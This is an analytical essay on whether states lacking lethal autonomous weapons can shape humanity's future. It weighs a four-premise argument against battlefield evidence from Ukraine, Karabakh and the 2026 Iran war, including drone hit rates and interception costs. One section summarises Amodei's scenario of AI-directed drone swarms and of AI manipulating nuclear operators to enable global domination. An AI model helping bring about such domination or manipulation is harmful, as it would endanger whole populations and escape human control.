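# Can states without lethal autonomous weapons shape the future of humanity? The concentration of military AI capability

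## What does the claim say, and what would have to be true for it to hold?

An autonomous weapon, once a person has activated it, uses sensor data to select and attack targets without further human intervention. Diplomats call such weapons lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS), and newspapers tend to call them killer robots. Governments have discussed what to do about them for more than a decade, mainly in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty whose members decide by consensus. Much of that discussion concerns law and ethics, such as whether a machine can tell a soldier from a civilian and who is responsible for its mistakes.

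Some writers also argue that states with usable numbers of these weapons (owner states) will decide the future of humanity, and that the rest (non-owner states) will live under terms that others set. The claim is hard to argue for or against when stated this loosely, because the definition above includes landmines, and nobody expects landmines to give their owners that kind of power.

### What counts as an autonomous weapon

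States have not all agreed on a definition of lethal autonomous weapons, according to the Congressional Research Service, which advises the US Congress. Many governments use the same definition as the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC). The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2025) describes how these weapons work. A person switches the weapon on. Its sensors measure something in the surroundings, such as heat, shape, speed or a radar signal, and the weapon compares the reading with a stored "target profile", which might be the infrared signature of a type of military vehicle. A match triggers the attack. The person who switched the weapon on may therefore not know exactly what it will hit, or when or where, as the Turkish news site Anews explained in November 2026. None of this requires AI, though AI widens the range of targets that a weapon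 can recognise.

A remotely piloted drone falls outside the definition because a pilot watching a video feed picks the target and decides to fire. This is true even if the drone flies itself to the area or locks on to a vehicle the pilot has already chosen. AI that only advises commanders, such as the decision-support systems armies use to sift large amounts of data, also falls outside the definition, and the ICRC treats these systems as a separate problem with separate risks. "Military AI" is a wider term that covers intelligence, planning, cyber operations and command as well as weapons, so a state could be very strong in military AI without owning any autonomous weapons.

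Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that warships carry to shoot down incoming missiles, is hard to classify. The missiles arrive too fast for a sailor to approve each burst, and the ICRC counts guns of this type as autonomous weapons, or at least as weapons with an autonomous mode. But Phalanx has a limited role. It defends one ship and fires at objects, and a crew member can stop it. The US Department of Defense put such systems in a separate category in its 2012 rules, which allowed human-supervised weapons to defend crewed ships and bases against very fast or very numerous attacks, as long as the weapons did not select people as targets.

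The claim about humanity's future has to concern mobile weapons that seek out an enemy's forces, in numbers large enough to decide a campaign. In *Why those who care about catastrophic and existential risk should care*, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns for limits on these weapons, separates weapons that kill people from "force-on-force" weapons, which fight other military systems. Campaigners worry most about the killing of people, but the argument about power between states depends at least as much on force-on-force weapons, because an army that cannot destroy the other side's tanks, ships and drones will not conquer it.

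### Owning one is a matter of degree

Even on this narrower meaning, states do not divide neatly into owners and non-owners. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* discusses the Altius drones made by the American company Anduril, which can recognise and track targets and hunt in groups. Anduril markets them with an operator who supervises and can intervene, but its chief executive said in 2023 that the operator makes the final decision on whether to engage. The same drone is an autonomous weapon if the operator only supervises, and a semi-autonomous one if the operator must approve each engagement. If the software already allows it, a government can switch from the second to the first by changing the operator's orders, without building anything new.

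American rules leave more room for such an order than many people suppose. Horowitz (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, complains that officials and commentators keep citing a requirement for a human "in the loop" that US policy does not contain. The policy asks for "appropriate levels of human judgment", which has no agreed meaning. Just Security nonetheless interprets the policy as authorising no offensive, fully autonomous weapons at present, and says the Pentagon has never directly said whether it fields any.

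In other cases the evidence is uncertain, so an outsider listing the states that own lethal autonomous weapons would have to guess at several entries. A 2021 UN report described Turkish Kargu-2 drones attacking retreating fighters in Libya without a data link to any operator, and some analysts concluded that the drones had acted alone. The manufacturer disputes this. Ukrainian intelligence has described the V2U, a Russian munition that appeared in February 2025, as able to find, select and attack a target without an operator.

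For the claim to hold, owning lethal autonomous weapons must also mean having enough of them and being able to replace and adapt them. Israel's Harpy drone has been able to hunt enemy radars by itself since the early 1990s. On the Pentagon's technical definition, Israel has arguably owned such weapons for more than thirty years, but this has not given it control over humanity's future. MeriTalk's *Hegseth Unveils Plans for Autonomous Warfare Command* reports that in September 2026 the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, drew the lesson from Ukraine that no one type of drone wins wars and that an army needs a system built to adapt. A state that buys a few hundred excellent drones, but cannot replace them or rewrite their software when the enemy learns to jam them, owns them only in a limited sense.

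### What "shaping the future" could mean

In the most modest sense, a state shapes the future if it survives and governs itself, keeping its territory and making its own laws. Vladimir Putin had something like this in mind when he told a conference in November 2025 that Russia could not become critically dependent on foreign AI and, according to Nuclear Engineering International, called this a matter of sovereignty.

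A more ambitious state wants to influence the rules and institutions that bind everyone, such as treaties, trade terms and technical standards. States without autonomous weapons already try to influence the rules on those weapons, with mixed results.

The strongest meaning of "shape the future of humanity" is to fix its long-run outcome. Writers on AI use the term "lock-in" for a political outcome that later generations cannot reverse. The clearest example would be a world government that nobody could ever remove.

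Running a country's own affairs, influencing world rules and settling humanity's long-run future are separate powers. A small country may run its own affairs for centuries with almost no say over world rules, and no state, however well armed, has yet settled the long-run outcome for everybody. If "shaping the future" means settling it single-handedly, states without lethal autonomous weapons certainly cannot do it, but almost none of the states that have them can either, so the claim is true but uninteresting. It becomes interesting if it means that one owner or a small group of owners will settle the outcome and that non-owners will have no part in it.

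### The argument in four premises

Spelled out, the argument runs like this:

1. Autonomous weapons will beat forces that lack them.
2. Few states will have them in decisive quantity.
3. Military superiority converts into lasting control over other states.
4. Non-owner states have no other lever strong enough to make up for the lack.

The strong conclusion is that states without lethal autonomous weapons cannot shape the future. The weak conclusion is that these states are more vulnerable to attack and pressure than they would be if they had the weapons. People often switch between the two without noticing.

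Premise 1 is about combat, and it concerns money as much as firepower. The cost-exchange ratio compares what an attacker spends to destroy a target with the cost of the target or its defence. A side that loses ten drones for every vehicle it destroys may still be winning if the ten drones together cost much less than the vehicle.

Premise 2 is about diffusion, the spread of a technology, and of the ability to use it well, from the first adopters to others. Airframes and explosives are not especially scarce. Frontier AI (the most capable general models at a given time) is scarcer, and so is compute, the computing power, mostly from specialised chips, used to train and run those models. How far premise 2 holds depends a good deal on whether states need the scarcer ingredients to build winning weapons or only the common ones.

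Premise 3 moves the argument from military victory to political control. A state can defeat an army without being able to run the loser's country for the next fifty years. In its full form, the premise requires a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead large enough for its holder to impose its will on all rivals and keep that position.

Premise 4 covers everything else a state might bargain with, including nuclear weapons, money, allies and control over supplies that the owners need. It matters most for middle powers, which have significant economic or diplomatic influence but are not superpowers.

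The weak conclusion requires only that autonomous weapons give an edge in some kinds of fighting and that at least one possible enemy has them. It can hold even if premise 2 is false. If 150 states owned the weapons and 40 did not, the 40 would still be more exposed, and they would face more potential attackers. It can also hold if premise 3 is false, since a raid or a blockade does harm even if the attacker never rules the target. Other levers may reduce the disadvantage without removing it.

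One argument for the weak conclusion hardly depends on who would win a war. Simmons-Edler, Badman and colleagues (2024) argue in *AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research* that replacing soldiers with machines reduces an attacker's casualties, and therefore the political backlash against offensive war. A government unwilling to send 20,000 of its young people across a border might send 20,000 machines. If so, a state without these weapons is more likely to be invaded, even if its odds of repelling an invasion have not changed.

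The strong conclusion requires every premise to hold. Without premise 1, the owners have no superiority to exploit. Without premise 2, the owners have to take one another into account, and a non-owner can choose among possible protectors or suppliers. Without premise 3, the owners win wars but then withdraw or get bogged down. Without premise 4, a non-owner can make domination not worth attempting. If any premise fails, the argument no longer shows that non-owners will have no say, although they could still lose it for some other reason.

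The argument needs all four premises to hold, which can be much less likely than any one of them holding. Suppose someone gives premise 1 a probability of 80%, and gives each later premise 80% on the assumption that the earlier ones hold. The probability that all four hold is then 0.8⁴, or about 41%. At 60% for each step, it is 13%. These numbers are illustrative. The later probabilities are conditional because a single development, such as one state racing far ahead in frontier AI, could make all four premises true at once. Anyone who expects that should put the later steps close to 100%, and will find the strong conclusion much more plausible than someone who thinks each premise depends on a separate development.

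How strong premise 3 must be also depends on what non-owners are supposed to lose. The owners have to conquer or coerce non-owners one by one to take away their self-government, but may only need to ignore them to shut them out of world rule-making. A person can reasonably fear being shut out of rule-making and still think the loss of self-government far-fetched.

### From Putin to Amodei

The best-known version of the idea comes from Putin, who said that whoever became the leader in AI "will be the ruler of the world". He was speaking to Russian pupils on 1 September 2017, in a televised lesson to open the school year. In his opening remarks, in the Kremlin's *National open lesson Russia Focused on the Future* (2017), he had told them that other countries had more people and better technology, and that Russia needed "qualitatively new advances" to maintain its sovereignty.

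The Associated Press' *Vladimir Putin says the leader in artificial intelligence 'will be the ruler'* (2017) reported more of Putin's remarks than the line people usually quote. He said it would be "strongly undesirable" for anyone to win a monopoly, and he promised that Russia would share its know-how with other nations. He also predicted that drones would fight future wars, and that a side whose drones had been destroyed by enemy drones would have no choice but to surrender. That prediction amounts to premise 1 and half of premise 3, but he gave no reason why a country that had lost its drones would not fight on with what remained. His "ruler of the world" sentence was about AI in general and did not mention weapons.

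A more careful exchange took place the same year on an internet forum for effective altruists, who try to work out how to do the most good. Elon Musk and more than a hundred experts had just asked the UN to ban autonomous weapons. Kyle Bogosian argued against supporting a ban in *Nothing Wrong With AI Weapons*. He had served in a field artillery unit and thought the critics had an idealised picture of how soldiers kill. Lee Sharkey replied in a comment. His main complaint was that Bogosian had left out what the weapons might do inside a country, but he also argued that they could upset relations between states. Sharkey wrote that not every state would be able to make highly autonomous weapons. The others would have to buy them from more advanced allies willing to sell, and states outside such alliances would be highly vulnerable to attack. As a result, alliances might shift in ways that were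 hard to predict, and some of the excluded states might turn to nuclear weapons.

Sharkey's argument supports the weak conclusion well, but it does not establish the strong one and was not meant to. His final step counts against premise 4, because a state that can protect itself by building a nuclear weapon has another source of leverage, however alarming.

Bogosian was unpersuaded. He could not think of a case in which alliances had shifted because of a new military technology. Countries sell arms and production licences to non-allies all the time, he wrote, and very few are on such bad terms with every advanced military power that none would sell to them. In the post itself, he had argued that economic power is the source of all military power, which would make the weapons more a result of a state's position than a cause of it. He told another commenter that armies automate slowly, since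 most industrialised countries still did without automatic loaders for tanks, which had existed for half a century.

Bogosian's strongest point is the one about sellers, which challenges premise 2. His point about alliances is weaker because he only failed to think of an example, rather than looking for one and finding none. Nuclear weapons are an obvious candidate, since much of the Cold War alliance system rested on an American promise to use them on behalf of countries that had none. States that buy weapons still depend on sellers, who can refuse the next shipment. Bogosian was also writing before the full-scale war in Ukraine, in which armies adopted cheap drones much faster than they had adopted tank loaders.

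Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, gave the fullest recent statement of the strong conclusion in his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*. He imagines a swarm of millions or even billions of armed drones, with powerful AI steering each drone locally and a still more powerful AI coordinating the whole swarm across the world. He writes that this swarm "could be an unbeatable army", able to defeat any military and to follow around every citizen of a country. The AI would also design better drones, speed up their manufacture and harden them against electronic attack.

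All four premises are in the essay. Premise 1 is the unbeatable army. For premise 2, Amodei argues that only comparably powerful AI could produce adequate counter-drones, and that each generation of AI helps build the next, so the leader may extend its lead and become very hard to catch. For premise 3, he fears a "global totalitarian dictatorship". For premise 4, he considers the most obvious lever, nuclear deterrence, and doubts it would hold. Powerful AI might find ways to locate nuclear submarines, manipulate nuclear weapons operators, or attack the satellites that detect launches. Or the attacker might attack anyway, since it is unclear that any government would start a nuclear war over a drone swarm.

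Amodei writes "could" and "might" throughout this passage, and he grants that deterrence may work but argues that the stakes are too high to rely on it. He is arguing for precaution rather than predicting that states without these weapons will lose their say. He also noted that most of the weapons then in use in Ukraine were not fully autonomous, so the army he describes is an extrapolation. He has an interest in the matter as the head of a company that supplies AI to the US military, although he worries openly about how few people might command such a force and lists AI companies among the dangers. He concludes that democracies should lead.

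Little in Amodei's essay depends on the drones. He thinks it possible that a country could take over others with AI surveillance and propaganda alone, with no clear moment at which anyone would consider a nuclear response. The advantage that worries him is a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", meaning a vast number of AI systems at or beyond the level of the best human experts, all working for one government. He writes that a state without an equivalent would be outsmarted at every turn, as mice would be in a war with humans. On this view, a state with second-rate AI would lose even if it had a hundred thousand autonomous drones, and a state that leads in frontier AI but has renounced such drones could presumably build them when it wanted to. A commenter on Bogosian's post made a similar point in 2017, placing autonomous weapons on the lowest layer of military AI, below strategic planning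 and the command of whole forces. If that is right, owning the weapons is only a rough indicator of the AI capability that matters.

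## What advantage do autonomous weapons give in war?

Premise 1 of the argument is that forces with autonomous weapons would beat forces without them. Military writers give about half a dozen reasons to expect this. Several of those reasons apply to any uncrewed machine, including remotely piloted drones, so the success of drones is not necessarily evidence for the premise.

### Where the advantage might come from

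A country's population limits how many soldiers it can field. Ukraine's armed forces want to take soldiers out of direct combat because Russia has many more of them, according to *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a March 2025 study by the Center for Strategic and International Studies. Russia faces limits too. Lidovky.cz's *Bezprecedentní krveprolití* (2026) reports a NATO official's estimate that Russia has had 455,000 soldiers killed or wounded since the start of 2026 and has recruited about 415,000. A state that could replace infantry with manufactured machines would escape this limit. Remotely controlled drones only loosen it, because each drone in the air still needs a pilot. One person might supervise fifty autonomous machines, although people would still have to transport, arm and repair them.

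Jamming is a more immediate reason to use autonomy. A pilot who flies a drone by radio loses control of it when the enemy jams the signal, which tends to happen on the final approach, close to the jammers. The usual solution is terminal guidance, in which the pilot flies within sight of the target and marks it on the screen. Software then tracks the image and steers the drone in, even if the link drops. CSIS found that the range at which the software could recognise a target had grown from 300 metres to about a kilometre in combat, and to two kilometres in good conditions. A weapon that finds its own target needs no link. Both armies in Ukraine also avoid jamming without autonomy, by controlling drones through long fibre-optic cables.

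Machines can also react faster than people. *Code, Command, and Conflict*, from Harvard's Belfer Center, predicts that AI will speed up decisions by merging data from many sensors at once. Speed matters most in missile defence, as with the Phalanx gun, and much less for a drone that waits an hour for a supply truck.

Autonomous weapons also reduce the need for skilled pilots. A good drone pilot needs long practice and may be killed soon after finishing it, whereas software that flies the difficult last stretch can be copied onto every drone in the army. CSIS reported that soldiers learned to use drones with autonomous features in 30 minutes to a day. Copying the software is also cheap, because Ukraine's targeting models have only millions of parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) and run on small commercial chips. *The LLM Mirage* (Gupta and Reddie, 2026) estimates that these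 models are about a thousand times smaller than the smallest large language models.

Copying software also copies its faults. Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues (2025), in *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications*, warn that AI weapons are brittle, meaning that their performance can collapse in conditions unlike those they were trained in. A targeting model trained in forests may misidentify vehicles in a desert. Copies of one model also tend to make the same mistakes, whereas human pilots make different ones, so an enemy who finds a paint pattern that fools one drone can probably use it to fool every drone running the same model.

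Of the sources of advantage, swarming is the closest to the army that Amodei imagines and the least tested. Drones in a true swarm would share what they see, divide up the targets and attack from several sides at once, and no human could direct them all individually. The Harvard group thinks such a network could overwhelm even the best current defences. In early 2025, CSIS found only small-scale experiments in Ukraine, and no swarm whose drones communicated, decided and adapted together.

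The last reason is that machines are expendable. Horowitz and Kahn (2026), in *First Ukraine, Now Iran*, use the term "precise mass" for large numbers of low-cost, increasingly autonomous weapons with accurate guidance. A commander can use them for attacks that nobody would order people to make, whether or not a pilot is steering the weapons.

### How far quality can make up for numbers

Frederick Lanchester, an English engineer, published a simple model of battle during the First World War that analysts still use to compare the effects of numbers and quality. In the model, sides A and B have A and B fighters, and each fighter destroys opponents at rate a on side A and rate b on side B. If everyone can see the enemy and aim, side A loses fighters at the rate bB and side B at the rate aA. Therefore, aA² − bB² stays constant throughout the battle. The sides are evenly matched when aA² = bB²,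 which is Lanchester's square law.

Suppose that 1,000 machines face 3,000 opponents. For a draw, a × 1,000² must equal b × 3,000², where a and b are the effectiveness of each machine and each opponent, so each machine has to be nine times as effective as each opponent. The numbers are squared because a larger force fires more shots and also takes longer to destroy. If each machine is twelve times as effective, the machines win and 500 of them survive.

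A different rule, the linear law, applies when people fire blindly into an area or fight separate duels. A shell that lands in a wood is more likely to hit somebody if more people are hiding there, so a larger force loses part of the benefit of its size. The two sides now draw when aA = bB, so the 1,000 machines need to be only three times as effective as their opponents. A state with a few excellent machines therefore does better in a dispersed, confused battle, while a state with many mediocre ones does better in an open battle, where the square law lets 3,000 machines fight 1,000 opponents to a draw even if each is only a ninth as effective.

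Lanchester's model doesn't fit one-way drones well. Its fighters keep shooting until they die, but a drone that explodes on its target can hit at most once, so it is more like ammunition. The expected number of hits is the number of drones multiplied by the hit rate, so a thousand drones score about 150 hits at a 15% hit rate and about 750 at 75%.

Both laws also leave out much of what decides wars. They start with two fixed forces and allow no replacements, though a side that loses 5,000 drones a month can carry on indefinitely if it builds 6,000. They account for terrain only through the choice between aimed and unaimed fire. They hold a and b constant, but in a real war each side tries to lower the other's value through jamming, camouflage, nets or new tactics. They also ignore that real armies retreat or surrender long before the last soldier falls. The laws help show how large a quality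 advantage would need to be, but finding out how large it has been requires evidence from actual wars.

### Nagorno-Karabakh and the case against a drone revolution

In the autumn of 2020 Azerbaijan defeated Armenian forces in Nagorno-Karabakh in about six weeks and released many videos of its drones destroying tanks and air-defence vehicles. Its best-known drone was the Turkish Bayraktar TB2. Commentators called the drones a "magic bullet", and a German defence institute concluded that Germany's own forces would hardly have stood a chance against an enemy with such equipment.

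No other recent war comes as close to the contest in premise 1, in which one side has many of the new weapons and the other has few or none. But human pilots flew the TB2 and chose its targets. Azerbaijan also used Israeli loitering munitions, which circle over an area until a target appears, and some of these can home in on a radar without human help. How often they did so is hard to establish because, as Simmons-Edler and colleagues point out, governments and manufacturers are often vague about whether anyone has used the autonomous modes of such weapons in combat.

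In a sceptical reply in *International Security*, Calcara, Gilli and colleagues (2022) examined the use of drones in Karabakh, Libya and Syria. They described air warfare since the 1960s as a competition between hiders and finders. Aircraft try to avoid detection, air defences try to detect them, and whichever does this badly is quickly destroyed. Drones continue this competition, so they argued that drones would not favour the attacker, because air defences and electronic warfare can defeat them. Nor would drones let weak armies catch up with strong ones, since they depend on expensive supporting equipment and highly trained people. Close combat would also continue, because troops on the ground can hide.

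Karabakh fits this account fairly well. Armenian air defences were mostly old Soviet models, and Azerbaijani infantry still had to fight its way into the hill town of Shusha before the war ended. Calcara and colleagues concluded that an outside power can restore the balance by giving a local ally air defences, jamming equipment and skilled personnel, a practical lesson that matters for states without the weapons.

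However, they studied only large drones, with a take-off weight above 600 kilograms, of which each side in a war might own a few dozen. In July 2022, *Air Defense and the Limits of Drone Technology* extended the argument to the early fighting in Ukraine, but it also focused on the vulnerability of drones like the TB2. Small first-person-view (FPV) drones, which pilots steer by watching live video from the drone's nose, had not yet spread across the front in the hundreds of thousands.

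Later sceptics did consider small drones. *Drones are Transforming the Battlefield in Ukraine But in an Evolutionary Fashion* (Pettyjohn, 2024) argues that drones had not fundamentally changed the character of war and would not determine who won in Ukraine. The Marine Corps Association's *What Military Revolution?* cites the analyst Amos Fox, who considers drones strategically irrelevant in long land campaigns because they cannot take or hold territory or protect the people who live there. *The drone revolution?*, a journal article from Cambridge University Press, criticises the debate for splitting into believers and sceptics, with little room in between. The fighting since 2023 suggests that the sceptics were right about some things and badly wrong about others.

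### What guidance software added in Ukraine

The most direct evidence on autonomy itself comes from CSIS, which reported that manually controlled drones hit their targets about 10 to 20% of the time, while drones that steered themselves on the final approach hit them about 70 to 80% of the time. Units therefore needed one or two drones per target instead of eight or nine. These figures are at least consistent with one another, since at a 12% hit rate a unit needs just over eight attempts on average for one hit.

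These figures come from interviews with officers and manufacturers, not from a controlled trial, and some of the manufacturers sell guidance modules. The standard for success was also loose, since Ukrainian forces expected the drone to land within a "reasonable radius", not on a chosen part of the vehicle. A person still picked the target, so these drones were not autonomous weapons. CSIS concluded that full autonomy was not yet present on the battlefield in early 2025. Russia's V2U was an exception, if Ukrainian intelligence has described it correctly.

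Ukraine began buying 10,000 AI-enhanced drones in 2024, equivalent to about 0.5% of the nearly 2 million drones it built that year. Breaking Defense (2025) cited an estimate that the military wanted AI guidance on at least half of the drones it bought in 2025, and predicted "easily a twelve-fold increase in killing power". That looks much too high. If half of a fixed number of drones hit 75% of the time and the other half 15%, the average is 45%, roughly three times the old rate. A twelve-fold increase would also have required four times as many drones.

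Progress in 2025 was slower than planned. In June, the Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* reported that neither Russia nor Ukraine had fully AI-powered drones. Engineers on both sides were working toward them by adding limited functions, such as target locking and image recognition, to new drones. According to Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine's AI drones have 18 months to outpace Russia*, the drones could not yet hit moving trucks.

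More recent figures combine guided and manual drones. UNIAN's *Unmanned Systems Forces Set a Record* (2026) reports totals for September to November 2026 from Robert Brovdi, who commands Ukraine's drone branch, the Unmanned Systems Forces. His crews flew 435,700 strike missions and hit 188,145 targets, or about 43 targets for every 100 missions. This rate can't be compared directly with CSIS's two rates, because one mission can hit several targets and the total covers everything from short-range drones to aircraft that reached Tyumen in Siberia.

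The guidance software seems to have undermined Calcara and colleagues' claim that drones would depend on highly trained operators. An army that can train people in a day depends on such operators much less. Their claim that drones need expensive supporting equipment has held up better. Ukrainian drones work inside a network of reconnaissance aircraft, acoustic sensors, mapping software and foreign satellites, and a state that bought only the drones would not get the same results.

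### What cheap drones did to the front line

Drones as a whole, whatever autonomy contributed, now cause most Russian losses in Ukraine. By the Ukrainian General Staff's count, Russia lost 46,230 soldiers killed or irrecoverably wounded in September 2026, 32,739 of them (about 70%) to drones. The Ukrainian Defence Ministry put the number killed or wounded by drones since January at 302,000, according to the Kyiv Independent's *302,000 Russian soldiers killed or wounded by Ukrainian drones since January* (2026).

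These are Ukraine's own figures about its enemy. The ministry says that officials check a video of each hit, which makes the count more reliable than most wartime claims, but units earn points for verified hits that they can exchange for equipment, so they have a reason to exaggerate. The NATO official who spoke of 455,000 Russian losses put the monthly figure since September at around 50,000 and agreed that drones cause most battlefield wounds. This roughly matches Kyiv's account, though NATO may rely partly on Ukrainian reporting.

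Brovdi put the cost at only $1,050 for each Russian soldier killed or wounded over the autumn, falling to $859 in November. He reported 82 deaths among his own troops in the same three months, against 50,289 Russian casualties. These figures are the clearest support for the idea that machines let an army fight with few losses of its own. They somewhat overstate the advantage, because they leave out losses among the Ukrainian infantry in front of the drone crews, who take much of the risk.

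This makes it hard to maintain Pettyjohn's view that the character of war had not changed. A Ukrainian military spokesman said in September 2026 that Russia had largely stopped using tanks in assaults because drones can destroy anything that moves within about 20 kilometres of the front. Her other claim has held up better, since drones have not decided who wins in the more than two and a half years since she wrote.

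Hiding also still works, as Calcara and colleagues said it would. *Ukraine's drone forces beat their daily record for Russian troops hit* (Vivdych, 2026) reports that when Russian troops attacked in fog towards the cities of Kramatorsk and Sloviansk on 13 November 2026, the Ukrainian drone forces' daily count of soldiers hit fell from 688 to 437. Two days are a small sample, but a 36% drop is about what one would expect of weapons that depend on cameras, and better software would not help much when the cameras see only fog.

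Fox objected that drones cannot take or hold ground, but Ukraine has tried to do so with robots. In December 2024, a Ukrainian brigade attacked Russian positions near Lyptsi, north of Kharkiv, using dozens of uncrewed ground vehicles and FPV drones but no infantry. Some vehicles carried machine guns and others cleared mines. CSIS counts the attack as a success, but notes that soldiers operated all the machines by remote control.

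In April 2026 President Volodymyr Zelensky announced that his forces had captured a position using only uncrewed machines. OKDIARIO's *Un misil de 2 millones de dólares para derribar un dron Shahed* (2026) describes the action, which took place in the summer of 2025 after two infantry attacks on the position had failed. Operators sent in four ground robots full of explosives, together with FPV drones. One robot blew open a shelter and another parked in front of it, and the surviving Russians wrote their surrender on a piece of cardboard. By the unit's own account, the robots had already taken the position when Ukrainian soldiers walked in twenty minutes later and occupied it without firing.

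A larger attempt seems to have gone badly. Russian channels published footage of what they described as 28 Ukrainian robots, most carrying grenade launchers, attacking near Lyman in late October 2026. Defence24's *28 robots for an assault?* (2026) relays the Russian claim that reconnaissance spotted the vehicles and drones destroyed them. Ukraine had not confirmed the action by 6 November. If the claim is true, the cheap drones that inflict heavy losses on infantry assaults also do so on robot assaults, and a ground robot costs more to replace than an FPV drone.

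Robots have had more success at holding ground than at taking it. One machine-gun robot held a position for 45 days in place of several soldiers, according to a British press report repeated in Antena 3's *Pentru prima dată de la începutul războiului, Ucraina atacă Rusia cu roboți* (2026). UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine's Ground Robots Just Passed 25,000 Missions a Month* reported that ground robots exceeded that number in August 2026. The great majority carry supplies or evacuate the wounded. Fox was right that machines alone seldom take territory, but "strategically irrelevant" was too strong, because an army that can feed its soldiers and evacuate its wounded under constant drone attack has a better chance of holding its ground.

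All this appears to have helped the defending side. Russia captured much less territory in 2026 than in earlier periods, according to an analysis by Mykola Beleskov summarised in Fakti.bg's *Atlantic Council* (2026). He partly credits small drones that hunt Russian reconnaissance drones and so blind Russian artillery. Calcara and colleagues had doubted that drones would favour the attacker because they expected air defences to shoot them down. On land they were right, but for a reason they did not foresee. Drones became so cheap and numerous that neither army can gather troops for an attack without losing many of them on the way.

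This counts against premise 1 as a step towards domination, because conquest requires attacking. But both armies in Ukraine have millions of drones, so the war there is no evidence of how an attacker with drones would fare against a defender with none. The attacker's task would be far easier, since the defender could not create the same killing zone.

### The price of shooting a drone down

The 2026 fighting in the Middle East comes closer to that unequal case, at least in the air. The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February, and Iran struck back mainly at the Gulf Arab states, which had expensive Western air defences but little experience with so many drones. CSIS's *Unpacking Iran's Drone Campaign in the Gulf* (2026) calculated from official and open sources that drones made up about 71% of recorded Iranian strikes in the first week. The United Arab Emirates alone detected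 1,422 drones in eight days.

Most of the drones were of the Shahed family, which fly long distances and explode on arrival. A Shahed-136 costs Iran between $20,000 and $50,000, and a Patriot missile to stop it costs about $4 million, 80 to 200 times as much. Supply was an even tighter constraint than money. Horowitz and Kahn note that Lockheed built only about 600 Patriot interceptors in 2025, and the Emirates reported 689 incoming drones by 2 March, the third day of the war.

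This widely cited cost ratio applies better to the Gulf states than to American forces. El Cronista's *A $4 million missile to stop a $35,000 drone* cites a CSIS estimate that American forces fired few if any Patriots at drones. They used air-to-air missiles costing up to $1 million each, which is less than a Patriot but still far more than a drone. The Gulf states relied on Patriots, and Bahrain may have fired up to 87% of its stock by late March.

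The price of an interceptor missile is best compared with the damage the drone would otherwise do. Comparing it with the price of the drone only helps predict who runs out of money first. Tiền Phong's *Lá chắn nghìn tỷ USD phơi bày sự thật khó chấp nhận* cites a report that Iran fired 4,670 one-way drones and more than 1,400 ballistic missiles at twelve countries before the ceasefire of 8 April. The defenders intercepted most of them, but energy facilities still suffered $58 billion of damage. At $35,000 each, the drones would have cost Iran about $163 million. Missiles did an unknown share of the damage, but on these figures a $4 million interceptor that saves a refinery is worth its price.

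Ukraine's interceptor drones do the same job more cheaply. They chase a Shahed and ram it or explode beside it. Each costs $2,000 to $4,000, and Ukrainian officials say they succeed more than 60% of the time. If so, a defender needs fewer than two on average per kill, and at $3,000 each would spend about $5,000 to destroy a $35,000 drone. The attacker now pays seven times as much as the defender, whereas with the Patriot the defender paid more than a hundred times as much as the attacker. Defence24's *Race for the skies* (2026) gives an even lower interceptor price of $1,000 to $2,000. These sums leave out radars, crews and failed launches, which no one seems to price in, but the change is too large for those costs to reverse it easily.

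Very little of this involved autonomous weapons. A Shahed flies to coordinates that someone entered before launch, so it doesn't search for or select a target. In June 2026 Ukraine's defence ministry announced an interceptor that automates 95% of the interception, but an operator still chooses the target and orders the attack. LUCAS, the American drone in the campaign, is a copy of the Shahed-136 that costs $10,000 to $55,000. DefenseScoop lists autonomy and swarming among its features, but that doesn't show that either was used in combat. The Washington Times (2026), reporting the drone's first use in combat, treated the role of AI on the battlefield as an open question.

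Iran's experience also suggests that cheap drones do not make up for weakness everywhere else. Iran imposed large costs on richer enemies. The Pentagon's estimate of the war's cost reached $47.1 billion by mid-October, including about $29 billion to replace munitions. Yet the drones did not stop American and Israeli aircraft from destroying Iranian missile launchers, and in November the US navy was still blockading Iran's ports. The side with the stronger conventional forces kept its advantage, as Calcara and colleagues would have predicted, though at a far higher cost than they might have expected.

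### How long an edge lasts

In Ukraine, countering a new weapon usually takes months. The air war of 2026 is the best example. In April 2024 Brave1, Ukraine's state defence-technology agency, held a competition for interceptor drones, which had to catch targets flying at up to 150 kilometres an hour. The drones proved effective in combat in 2025 and reached large numbers in spring 2026. They destroyed more than 3,500 Russian drones of various types in May 2026 alone, according to Ukrainian figures in *A war of drones* (Harasym, Kelm and Holovinskyi, 2026), and Russian launches declined.

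Russia then sent faster, jet-powered drones, about 350 in June and 1,500 in July, and the share that Ukraine shot down fell. Harasym and colleagues blame Ukraine's leaders for failing to anticipate this. In September Ukraine stopped only about 55% of 2,730 jet drones, so more than 1,200 got through. The Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine now shooting down 80% of Russia's jet-powered drones, Drapatyi says* (2026) reported that by 6 December, according to commander-in-chief Mykhailo Drapatyi, Ukraine was stopping at least 80% of them and 95 to 100% of the older propeller-driven kind. But American-made F-16 fighters accounted for 40% of the jet drones shot down, and they were short of missiles.

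Ukraine took two years to develop its counter and field it in quantity, and this gave it the advantage for perhaps a few months before Russia's response gave Russia the advantage for a few months more. Drapatyi's percentages come from a commander describing his own forces, but he had no obvious reason to exaggerate a problem he called "bloody awful". Drones are still vulnerable to air defence, which is central to Calcara and colleagues' argument, but that vulnerability is no longer decisive when a country can launch thousands of drones a month and accept the loss of four in five.

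Copying can also be quick. Sources told CSIS that either side could reproduce the other's hardware within weeks, but that encrypted software took much longer. The United States, which has the world's largest defence budget, needed eighteen months to turn a captured Iranian design into its LUCAS drone. Russia had already built its own version of the Shahed, which resists jamming better than the original. Wreckage in the Emirates suggests that Iran may have fired one of these Russian copies in March 2026.

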